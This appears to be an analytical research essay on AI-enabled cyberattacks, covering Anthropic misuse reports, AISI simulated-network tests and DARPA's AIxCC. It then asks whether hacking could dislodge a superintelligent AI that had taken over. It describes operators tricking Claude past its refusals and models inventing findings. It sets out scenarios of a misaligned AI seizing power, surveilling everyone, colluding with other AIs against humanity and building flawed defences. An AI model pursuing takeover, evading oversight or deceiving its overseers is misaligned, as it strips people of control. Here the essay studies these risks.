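In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who had used the company's Claude AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision, to steal data and extort the owners. According to the report, the criminal may have hit at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent scanned for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal move through networks and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

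One person with an AI subscription has about as few resources as an attacker can have. But this criminal scanned thousands of remote-access systems and picked targets opportunistically, so the 17 victims were probably among the easiest of them. The case is good evidence that AI lets one person rob many organizations, but it is no evidence that AI gets them past controls that work.

Some later cases are more impressive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one developer's stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another intrusion, a suspected affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

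The same report describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. With Claude's help, the activist built an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and it worked on at least four sites. Such flaws, called zero-days, used to be out of reach for most small groups. If one person can now find and exploit one, that limit is weakening.

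The activist also ran the campaign for a month on stolen keys to paid AI services, so other people paid for the computing. An attacker who steals both the login and the AI access needs very little money.

Anthropic says these are its most notable cases, not typical misuse, but they may still show where misuse is heading. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, but how well they coordinated AI agents did.

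### The espionage campaign and its critics

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) claimed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to the report. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

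The operators used social engineering to get Claude to cooperate, claiming that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so someone had to check its results.

Several security experts did not believe the account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes security researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other companies check for the same intruders. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get the models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". According to The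 Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had taken the report seriously that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him.

The complaint about missing evidence was fair, since outsiders had only Anthropic's account of what had happened. Anthropic's September 2026 report does list such traces for several groups. Tentler's doubt about what the models could do now looks weaker, because independent tests in 2026 found that models could carry out long attacks by themselves. Those tests don't show how much of the 2025 campaign was automated.

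Even if every detail is right, the campaign is poor evidence about small attackers, because Anthropic called the group well-resourced and only about five of its 30 attempts would have succeeded. Anthropic's forecast that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale is more relevant.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured this more carefully by building a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker can take over the network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, and that the attacker's goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database.

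AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an attack on AISI's simulated network. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the results AISI published in December for a harder network called Zero Energy.

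| Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts (22 steps on average) |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
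| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

With only ten attempts each, the gap between three and six successes could be luck. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the two Astra models is much harder to explain as luck.

The first network was easy to attack. Mythos Preview started with access to it, the network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access.

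AISI designed Zero Energy to be harder and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The network belongs to a fictional research company and has separate account systems for its offices, administrators and research. Software protects individual computers, and administrators work from a dedicated machine. Astra had to take administrative control of the research systems without being given a password for them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

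At those prices, the $10,000 RAND allowed for an operation by one capable specialist would pay for 59 runs of the newer model. This result casts doubt on the assumption in RAND's scale that an attacker with a small budget can do only simple things.

However, Zero Energy still had no security team watching it, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so a criminal using the public version would face refusals that the testers did not.

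The missing security team matters most. If each of 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of alerting somebody who would act on it, even a model that never failed at a step would get through unnoticed only about 19 percent of the time. In September Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra was much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but scored only 52 percent to Sol's 51 percent on tasks that involved avoiding detection. Irregular also found that Astra's attacks did not extend to fully hardened targets, though this may only reflect a stricter definition of "hardened" than AISI's.

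Real companies are often worse protected than the simulation, though. CISA's testers went unnoticed inside a mature organization for months. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the AISI result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could breach some British companies' networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. In 2026, AI developers' own agents also broke into real organizations during tests.

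### Deceiving people more cheaply

AISI's simulated networks had no employees, and many of the intruders in earlier sections got in by deceiving employees. AI clearly reduces the work this takes. Anthropic found that a group it linked to Russian espionage used AI to research targets, prepare and send phishing emails, and watch for successes, while the humans mostly refined the instructions. Anthropic gave no success rate, so the case doesn't show whether AI's messages were more convincing than a person's.

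If AI makes phishing messages more persuasive, a large company may not notice much difference, because a mass text like the one sent to Cloudflare's staff will usually fool somebody anyway. Better persuasion would matter more to an attacker who needs to fool one particular person, such as an engineer who looks after an exchange's wallets. The tailored emails from CISA's testers worked on two of seven people, while the texts at Cloudflare worked on about 4 percent. The samples are tiny and the two requests were different, but if AI can build rapport with thousands of people at once, attackers will no longer have to choose between approaching people carefully and approaching many of them.

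Verification can also take less work. A hardware key checks every login with almost no extra effort, however many fake pages AI can produce. Checks that depend on a person, such as verifying a caller who asks to reset a lost login, take much more.

More impostors would make strict help desk checks easier to justify. If AI makes impostors a hundred times as common, the check that blocked about 100 genuine employees for each impostor would block only about one. The danger comes when attackers can easily make many calls but companies still use the rules they wrote when impostors were rare.

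### Flaws that defenders found first

The best-measured evidence that AI helps defenders comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Organizers planted flaws in the code so they could count how many the systems found.

In the August 2025 AIxCC final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA reports this as 86 percent found and 68 percent fixed, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. Those percentages match a total of 63, the number of challenges in the final. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* instead counts 70 planted flaws, which makes the shares 77 and 61 percent. A company running only one team's system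 would find fewer flaws than the seven teams found together.

On average, each successful task cost about $152 and each fix took 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They produced fixes for 11 of these, all in Java software, but for none of the six in C, an older language common in operating systems. The results for planted flaws may therefore somewhat overstate how well the systems handle real ones.

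DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to continue their work on important real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reports. If DARPA paid out the whole sum, each flaw cost about $17,000. That is much more than $152, but still cheap if the flaw is in a program that millions of people use.

Newer models find far more flaws, if their makers are right. Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, some decades old. It withheld the model from the public but gave technology companies access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it, however. In May OpenAI limited a preview of its GPT-5.5 Cyber model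 to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. When Astra found and used two zero-days in one of OpenAI's own tests, the company began disclosing them to the software's maintainers, Fortune (2026) reported.

Defenders may have another advantage because they can show the AI their source code. The Decoder reports that XBOW, a security company, found that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could read the source. Attackers usually can't read a company's private code, but both sides can read open-source code.

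AI also finds bad settings. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for them in a test copy of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems. AI has been less useful for watching networks for attacks. When the security company Simbian tested 11 models on realistic records of attacks, all of them fell well short as stand-alone defenders, according to SecurityBrief. Simbian sells AI tools for this work, so it had some reason to show that a model alone isn't enough.

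### How long the head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers get something as good. Before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it also applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts that look risky. An attacker can rephrase a request until one gets through, but an intrusion takes many requests, and each gives OpenAI another chance to notice.

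Anyone can download an open-weight model, and nobody can monitor it when it runs on an attacker's own computers. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested trailed the strongest models by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027.

That is enough time for some organizations but far too little for others. A US health official said that patching a flaw takes 491 days on average in health care, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. If a software maker finds a flaw on the first day of a six-month head start and takes two months to release a fix, a company that installs it 90 days later has about a month to spare. A hospital that takes 491 days is exposed for about a year after attackers get the model. The hospital may be at risk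 well before the six months are up, because attackers can study the fix to work out what it repairs.

AI can write a fix quickly, but someone still has to test and install it. Haigh advises dealing with flaws within hours, not days. A cloud company that updates all its own servers centrally might manage that, but the organizations that most need a head start are the least able to use one.

### What analysts expect

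*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes much the same point about what it calls trailing-edge organizations, those that are slow to adopt security measures. It argues that skilled labour used to limit most stages of an attack, including social engineering, and that AI could replace that labour and so produce far more attacks. Attackers might then have an AI agent spend a few hours on a small organization that was never worth a week of a skilled hacker's time.

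Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious about the overall effect. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he gathered nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 about the character of cyber conflict, and asked how AI would change each one. He listed 44 expected effects and concluded that the field was too varied for a single answer. His later CSET policy brief, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, added that defenders can improve their odds in several ways.

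*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepts that AI has so far mostly helped defenders, who use it to watch large networks and react quickly. But it expects that the newest models could help attackers more, partly because the best models are becoming more expensive to run. A successful attack on Zero Energy cost $168, so cost doesn't yet look like much of an obstacle to either side.

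By December 2025, after the espionage campaign, Lohn was more worried. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes his argument that adaptive attackers working at large scale could break defence in depth. Suppose a company has three independent controls that each stop nine attempts in ten. One attempt in 1,000 gets through, so an attacker needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of success. If each attempt takes a human expert 20 hours at $100 an hour, the total is about $1.4 million. At $168 per attempt, the total is about $116,000, which a criminal who has collected one or two large ransoms could afford.

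The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated attacks on one company usually aren't. It also assumes that the defender changes nothing during hundreds of failed attacks. A company that noticed the first few and tightened its controls could make later attacks much harder. If nobody read the alerts, an AI agent could keep trying for as long as it needed.

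## Would a defender that is itself a superhuman AI have the same weak points?

An incumbent AI would presumably read its alerts, so an attacking agent could not keep trying unnoticed as it might at a careless company. The incumbent would differ from MGM or Binance in many other ways. These differences matter because the hacking analogy assumes that an incumbent AI would have the same weak points as large organizations and that breaking in would be enough to dislodge it.

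### Which human weaknesses would carry over

The table lists the features that helped the human attackers. Its judgments are guesses, because nobody has observed an incumbent AI, and they assume the AI already runs most of its own operations.

| What helped the human attackers | Would it help a challenger? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Staff whom an impostor can fool | Partly | The incumbent has no tired help desk workers, but AI models also fall for tricks, and one trick may work on every copy |
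| Suppliers with access | Mainly early on | The incumbent may at first need people to run chip factories and power stations. Later it could do this work itself |
| Unpatched software | Probably not for long | It can search for flaws on a huge scale and install fixes at once, though it can't replace faulty chips as quickly |
| Slow detection | Probably not | Copies could check every alert within seconds, unlike the defenders in CISA's test |
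| Legal limits on striking back | No | A hacked company that breaks into its attacker's computers may be committing a crime. No court stands above the incumbent |
| Attackers safe from arrest | Only if its control is incomplete | A challenger would need a refuge like North Korea's, outside the incumbent's reach |
| Many targets to choose from | No | There is one incumbent. It may have thousands of sites, but entering the weakest gains little unless it leads to the others |
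| Unlimited retries | Not against the live system | A failed attempt alerts the incumbent, which can then look for the challenger |

Help desks reset logins because people lose phones and forget passwords. An AI running on its own servers doesn't need that service, but it does need a way to admit a new machine when an old one breaks, and an impostor could target that procedure. The AI could make it far stricter than MGM's help desk checks, since a new server can wait a week for approval without annoying anyone.

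The incumbent's advantage in finding flaws could be enormous. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a misaligned AI that takes over the world by 2030. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, quotes the scenario's figure of 100 million copies thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person. Together they would do 240 billion hours of human-speed thinking every hour. At that rate, the 13.8 billion hours that Brian needed in Anderson's example would take about three and a half minutes.

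That estimate treats every flaw as equally hard to find. Even if difficulty varies, after the incumbent has searched at that rate for a year, a challenger who spends a billion hours would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of finding a flaw. The challenger's chances are better if the incumbent's copies all overlook the same kind of flaw, or if the incumbent keeps rewriting its code.

Practising in private is the main way a challenger could recover some of the lost retries. If it had kept a copy of the incumbent's software from before the takeover, it could look for flaws in it without setting off any alarm, as Paddy did. A careful incumbent would therefore replace any software that its rivals might have copied.

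If these verdicts are right, much of what helped Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters was having many organizations to target, all staffed by people and bound by law. Someone attacking a superhuman AI would do better to look for weaknesses that come from its size and complexity, or from its being an AI.

### Weak points an AI may add

Tarn Freight's 40,000 employees differ from each other, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. An AI that filled every job with copies of itself would lose that variety. Suppose each copy misses one malicious request in 100, and a tenth of the requests it misses would fool every copy. Having a second copy check the first one's work cuts the misses to about one in 925, but adding more copies can never bring them below one in 1,000. Bybit's three approvers had the same problem because they all relied on the same web page.

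Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss a partial remedy in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether advanced AI could keep an institution stable for millions of years. The institution could give its AI systems slightly different backgrounds, ask each for an independent judgment and follow the majority. They proposed this to guard against random changes in the systems' values. It would help much less against a flaw that all the systems picked up in the same training.

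Rival AIs might share the flaw too. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that competition might not produce real diversity, because hundreds of competing companies would still train their AIs with similar methods and data. If he is right, an AI challenger might find the incumbent's weak point by studying itself.

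The incumbent can test its copies in simulated situations, but it can't simulate everything. Forethought's paper gives the factors of a very large number as an example. Anyone can check that two large primes multiply to a given number, but finding them from the number alone is, as far as anyone knows, impractical. An AI could pass every test and still misbehave on seeing the two primes, because its testers had no way to produce them. The paper proposes supervising an AI whenever it meets an input it can recognize as unprecedented.

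*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) makes the more ambitious claim that even a superintelligent AI might have stable delusions that make it choose badly in rare situations. The paper counts a weakness as an Achilles heel only if designers or training can introduce it, it lasts, it causes failures in unusual situations, and it does little or no harm in ordinary ones.

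One of his examples is a game with two boxes. A predictor who has the AI's source code works out which box the AI will choose, puts a loss of $1 in that box and a gain of $3 in the other, and invites it to play. Suppose the AI follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it would cause. The boxes are already filled, so the AI treats their contents as fixed. If it thinks the loss is in box A with probability p, it expects 3 − 4p dollars from choosing A and 4p − 1 from choosing B. The better of these is always at least $1, so the AI agrees to play and loses $1 every round.

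Such a weakness would be hard for a challenger to use. The predictor needs an accurate model of the AI, and surviving humans would probably not have its source code. An AI that noticed its steady losses might also change how it makes decisions, unless the flaw prevented that. Casper claimed only that highly capable systems could have such flaws. He said evidence that people could rarely or never build highly capable systems with these flaws would refute his claim.

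The closest thing to experimental support for such weak points comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that a much weaker player, trained to lure a superhuman program into blunders, won more than 97 percent of its games against it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that newly trained attackers could still beat the program after three kinds of defence were tried. This kind of training requires a copy of the opponent that the attacker can play as many times as it needs, so an attacker who could practise only against the real defender would be in a much worse position.

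An AI also needs chips, electricity and people or machines to maintain them. Cutting off its chip supply would weaken it slowly. If 5 percent of its chips failed each year and it could replace none, it would still have about 60 percent after ten years. Cutting its electricity would work at once, but the challenger would have to do it at every important site, including any with their own generators.

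Human labour is probably the most useful of these dependencies to the incumbent's opponents for as long as it lasts. Workers can refuse to maintain a power station without hacking anything, though the incumbent could pay, deceive or threaten them. Forethought's argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, so it applies only once AI could replace these workers. An incumbent that took power before then would, for a time, defend its computers better than any human could but still need human workers.

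### What proven software can guarantee

A company can usually say only that nobody has recently found a serious flaw in its software. For small programs, engineers can do better with formal verification. They write a specification, an exact description of what the program should do, and prove that the code matches it in every case the specification covers. A computer checks each step of the proof.

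The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. The seL4 project points out that its proof rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Further security proofs show that a program can't change data it has no permission to change or acquire more authority than the system's designers gave it.

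DARPA tested how much this helps in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, hired testers broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by seL4's developers. According to DARPA's *HACMS* case study, Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune.

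Engineers then divided the mission computer's software into separate compartments on top of seL4 and rewrote the most critical parts. The testers attacked the new version for six weeks and failed. Next, the programme gave them control of the compartment that ran the camera, as if they had already broken in. Even with all the code and documentation, they couldn't get out of it. In February 2017, the testers attacked the helicopter in flight with people on board, and it kept flying normally.

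Little Bird comes closer to the strict definition of well defended than almost any corporate victim, because professionals tested its controls under conditions that favoured the attackers. Most of its software had no proof, and the engineers expected the camera's ordinary Linux system to have flaws. They relied on the compartments to make a break-in there almost useless to an attacker. An incumbent AI could isolate its least trusted systems in the same way, so that a challenger who broke into one would gain very little.

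Even with the compartments, an intruder who controls the camera can send false pictures through the channel the camera is supposed to use. On Little Bird, another program checked the incoming data, but such a check can miss false data that looks plausible. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also notes that its design example left out radio jamming and attempts to overwhelm the ground station's radio link. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that threatens the HACMS approach when a drone relies on it alone.

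A proof is also only as good as its assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, and several matter for an AI that has to resist a clever attacker:

- **Hardware.** The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the chip and that it works as its formal model predicts. A cosmic ray that changes a value in memory is enough to void the guarantee.
- **Unproven code.** On one family of chips the kernel includes about 340 lines of low-level code that the developers checked by hand. About 1,200 lines that run at start-up are also outside the proof.
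- **Devices.** Some devices can write directly to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that they are absent or behave properly.
- **Timing.** A program may learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in its model, and timing isn't one of them.

Attackers can sometimes cause hardware faults deliberately. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change values in memory it had no right to write to by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory. Correct software can't prevent this if the chip allows it. Verifying the hardware would partly solve the problem, and Buterin recommends making critical chips with processes designed to allow checking. Timing leaks also remain an open problem. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) worked on extending the seL4 proof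 to a protection against them.

The same pattern appeared in a test of lean-zip, a file compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in the language Lean. In April 2026, the developer kirancodes had an AI agent attack it with more than 105 million automatically generated trials, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The agent found no memory errors in the proven code. It did find one in the software that runs every Lean program, and it found that a malicious file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proven correct.

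The size of the kernel's proof also shows why verification has been limited to small programs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that the kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, a 30-million-line operating system would need about 690 million lines of proof.

AI may be changing this quickly. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026), general-purpose models failed to prove a representative seL4 theorem even after several rounds of corrections. By July, Philipp (2026) reported in *The Prover Is the Judge* that AI agents had written and verified a range of security software with roughly a 20th to a 40th of the human supervision needed for comparable work by hand. The proof checker settled 49,280 claims about the code. But most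 of the software was proved only to be free of crashes and similar runtime errors, and other checks found defects that the proof checker could not detect.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, defenders still have to decide what to prove. *VeriBench* (2026) found that stating the right theorem was at least as big an obstacle for AI as proving it. If a specification lets any machine with a valid key join the network, software can be proven to meet it and still admit a thief with a stolen key. Nora Ammann, who runs a programme at the British research funder ARIA, wrote in the programme's thesis that the ability to verify software had not kept pace with AI's ability to write it (Ammann, 2026). An incumbent AI would also have to work out what to prove, although it could put far more effort into this than any company can today.

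### The argument for a secure incumbent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He thought a project with such a lead might use it to suppress its competitors and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. *What is lock-in?* describes how Riedel builds on this idea, arguing that if an AI singleton's values don't change, they are locked in.

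Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that almost nobody, apart from an alien civilization, could overthrow an institution that already had uncontested military and economic dominance. AI systems loyal to the institution would do all its essential work, so people couldn't bring it down by refusing to help. It would keep copies of everything important all over the Earth, so an attack would have to succeed worldwide. And it could have enough loyal AI systems to assign one to watch each person.

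The surveillance sounds least practical. The paper put the cost of renting chips with roughly a human brain's computing power, or more, at about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's total output. But the paper reports that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of six to 300 per decade. Another decade of that would bring the cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year, and an economy run by AI might be much larger than today's. According to the paper, far less surveillance would probably be enough.

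The paper comes closest to the hacking analogy in a short aside on attempts to destroy a dominant institution. "Our main uncertainty here is about cybersecurity", it says, because some hack might cause worldwide problems in a centralized world that it couldn't cause in a more divided one. Lapsus$ is a small example, since a single level of administrator access could lock a whole company out of its cloud account. If the dominant institution ran everything through one system, a challenger who broke into it would have access to everything.

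The paper's wider argument includes a reply to this worry. A serious attempt to destabilize the institution would probably take many actions, each of which could give the challenger away, and the institution could learn from every mistake it noticed. This is the defender's argument about ten chances to raise an alarm, except that the alarms would be better. The argument fails if one action is enough, so the institution's safety would depend a good deal on whether it had avoided building any such single point of control.

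### If defence wins, whom does it protect?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says that both the public and professionals commonly believe true cybersecurity is a lost cause, and he disagrees. The hacking analogy depends on a similar belief, that every large system always has a usable hole and so the incumbent's must have one too.

Buterin expects the "endgame" of cybersecurity to strongly favour defenders. He cites a falling trend in errors per thousand lines of carefully written code, though his figures come from a survey he had an AI tool compile. His better argument is that a developer with a very good bug-finding AI will use it before releasing the software, leaving little for attackers to find. He expects bugs to survive where the designers' intentions are themselves complicated, and in software that isn't important enough to secure. He says neither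 exception applies to whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce code without such flaws, superintelligence is much less powerful than *AI 2027* supposes. Similar reasoning applies to hacking an AI that is already in power. An AI strong enough to hold the world should be able to secure the few systems that keep it in power, so one that can't secure them may not be strong enough to take over.

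Buterin argues that the leading AI could not easily destroy everybody else. Strong defences help humans and weaker AIs who build them before any AI takes over, but once an AI holds power, the same defences protect it. He acknowledges that in the short term, an attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug-finder will find many bugs, and he thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

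His critics doubted that the defences would exist in time. Demski objected that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could decline to build any defence that would get in its way, or build it badly. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought humans might catch this by asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 best defensive projects, and treating a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo replied that people would struggle to tell an evil AI from one that merely had different priorities, and that those who did become suspicious would not persuade enough others.

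Thane Ruthenis extended the worry to mathematical proofs, arguing that a superintelligence asked for tools with a proof of safety would design them to exploit errors in the proof-checking program or in human understanding of what the tools did. The flaw beneath lean-zip makes this less far-fetched, although it wasn't a flaw in proof checking. seL4's developers use a checker designed to depend on as little code as possible. They consider an undetected false proof much less likely than a wrong assumption, but they weren't considering a superhuman opponent trying to produce one.

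### A small lead and a large one

How quickly a lead grows matters as much as its size. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin described three possibilities. In one, all AIs improve exponentially at the same rate, so the ratio between their capabilities stays constant. For example, if capability doubles every four months, an AI six months behind the leader always has about 35 percent of the leader's capability.

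If improvement itself speeds up, the ratio between the leader's capability and a follower's grows. Suppose an AI's capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current month and T is the month when the formula reaches infinity. An AI six months behind then has capability proportional to 1/(T + 6 − t). The leader is 1.25 times as capable two years before T, twice as capable six months before, and seven times as capable one month before. Real improvement would hit some limit first, but the same delay could matter much more late in the race than early. In Buterin's worst case, a single leap lets one AI find every further improvement before the others and take over.

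Kokotajlo thinks a well-meaning AI probably couldn't make up a six-month lead held by a misaligned one. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. Davidson disagrees because he expects an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, and a rival six months behind could use those years too.

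They may be picturing different contests. Six months of faster thinking might decide a fight over software, because a hack can spread in minutes, but in a fight over factories and power stations the side that is behind has time to react. The most vulnerable incumbent is therefore one that is only slightly ahead and still building its physical infrastructure, though it may not count as an incumbent yet.

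### What each challenger would need beyond entry

Surviving humans and a later aligned AI, one whose goals fit human interests, would face different problems.

| Challenger | Incumbent slightly ahead | Incumbent far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving humans | Poor odds alone, better if the incumbent still needs their labour or another AI helps them | Almost no chance by hacking, unless a flaw from before the takeover survives |
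| Later aligned AI | The best odds of the four, especially with a way of finding flaws that the incumbent lacks | Has to become strong without the incumbent noticing |

Even if surviving humans got into one of the incumbent's systems, they would still have to disable every copy that could rebuild the rest, which would be like evicting an intruder that had spread through the whole world. If the incumbent kept backups at 1,000 sites, and the humans had an independent 99 percent chance of disabling each one, their chance of disabling all of them would be about one in 23,000. To have a 90 percent chance overall, they would need about a 99.99 percent chance at each site.

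They would also need somewhere to prepare. Buterin's hopes for defence depend on some local authorities being outside the leading AI's control, on the AI being unable to hack all their defences at once, and on people still believing that defence is worth the effort. Against an AI already in control, humans might have none of these. Their best option would probably be to refuse to do work that the AI can't yet do for itself, since that takes no hacking skill. Even a credible threat of serious damage might help, since Buterin argues that a high chance of partial failure may deter an AI in a strong position from attacking.

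Humans might instead look for allies among rival AIs. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Finnveden thought that if there were several superintelligences, all misaligned, they would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of them might prefer a bargain with humans against the rest. Ruthenis answered that humans could not enforce such a bargain or check that it was genuine, so the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful.

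A later aligned AI could match the incumbent's speed and run many copies of itself, so it would be a far stronger opponent than the humans. But it would first have to be built, which requires chips, electricity and someone to train it, and Forethought suggests in its paper that a dominant institution might ban any AI better than its own. According to the paper, a loyal AI can't easily supervise a much more capable one because it may not understand what the other is doing.

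The ban would have a drawback for the incumbent, which would have to solve its own alignment problem before building a more capable successor, since a successor with different goals could become the challenger. The paper considers an institution that keeps using a less capable kind of AI because its goals are more stable, and accepts that superior AI might threaten it. Such an incumbent would have to prevent everyone else from discovering superior AI, possibly for a very long time. This looks like a better opening for a challenger than an unpatched system, because the incumbent could not close it with more computing power alone.

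If the aligned AI won control of the incumbent's computers, it would also have to run the power stations, factories and food supply that the incumbent had been running, and keep the incumbent's remaining copies from regaining control. The humans on its side would need a way to confirm that it was aligned, and one of the two AIs might have built the tools they used to check.
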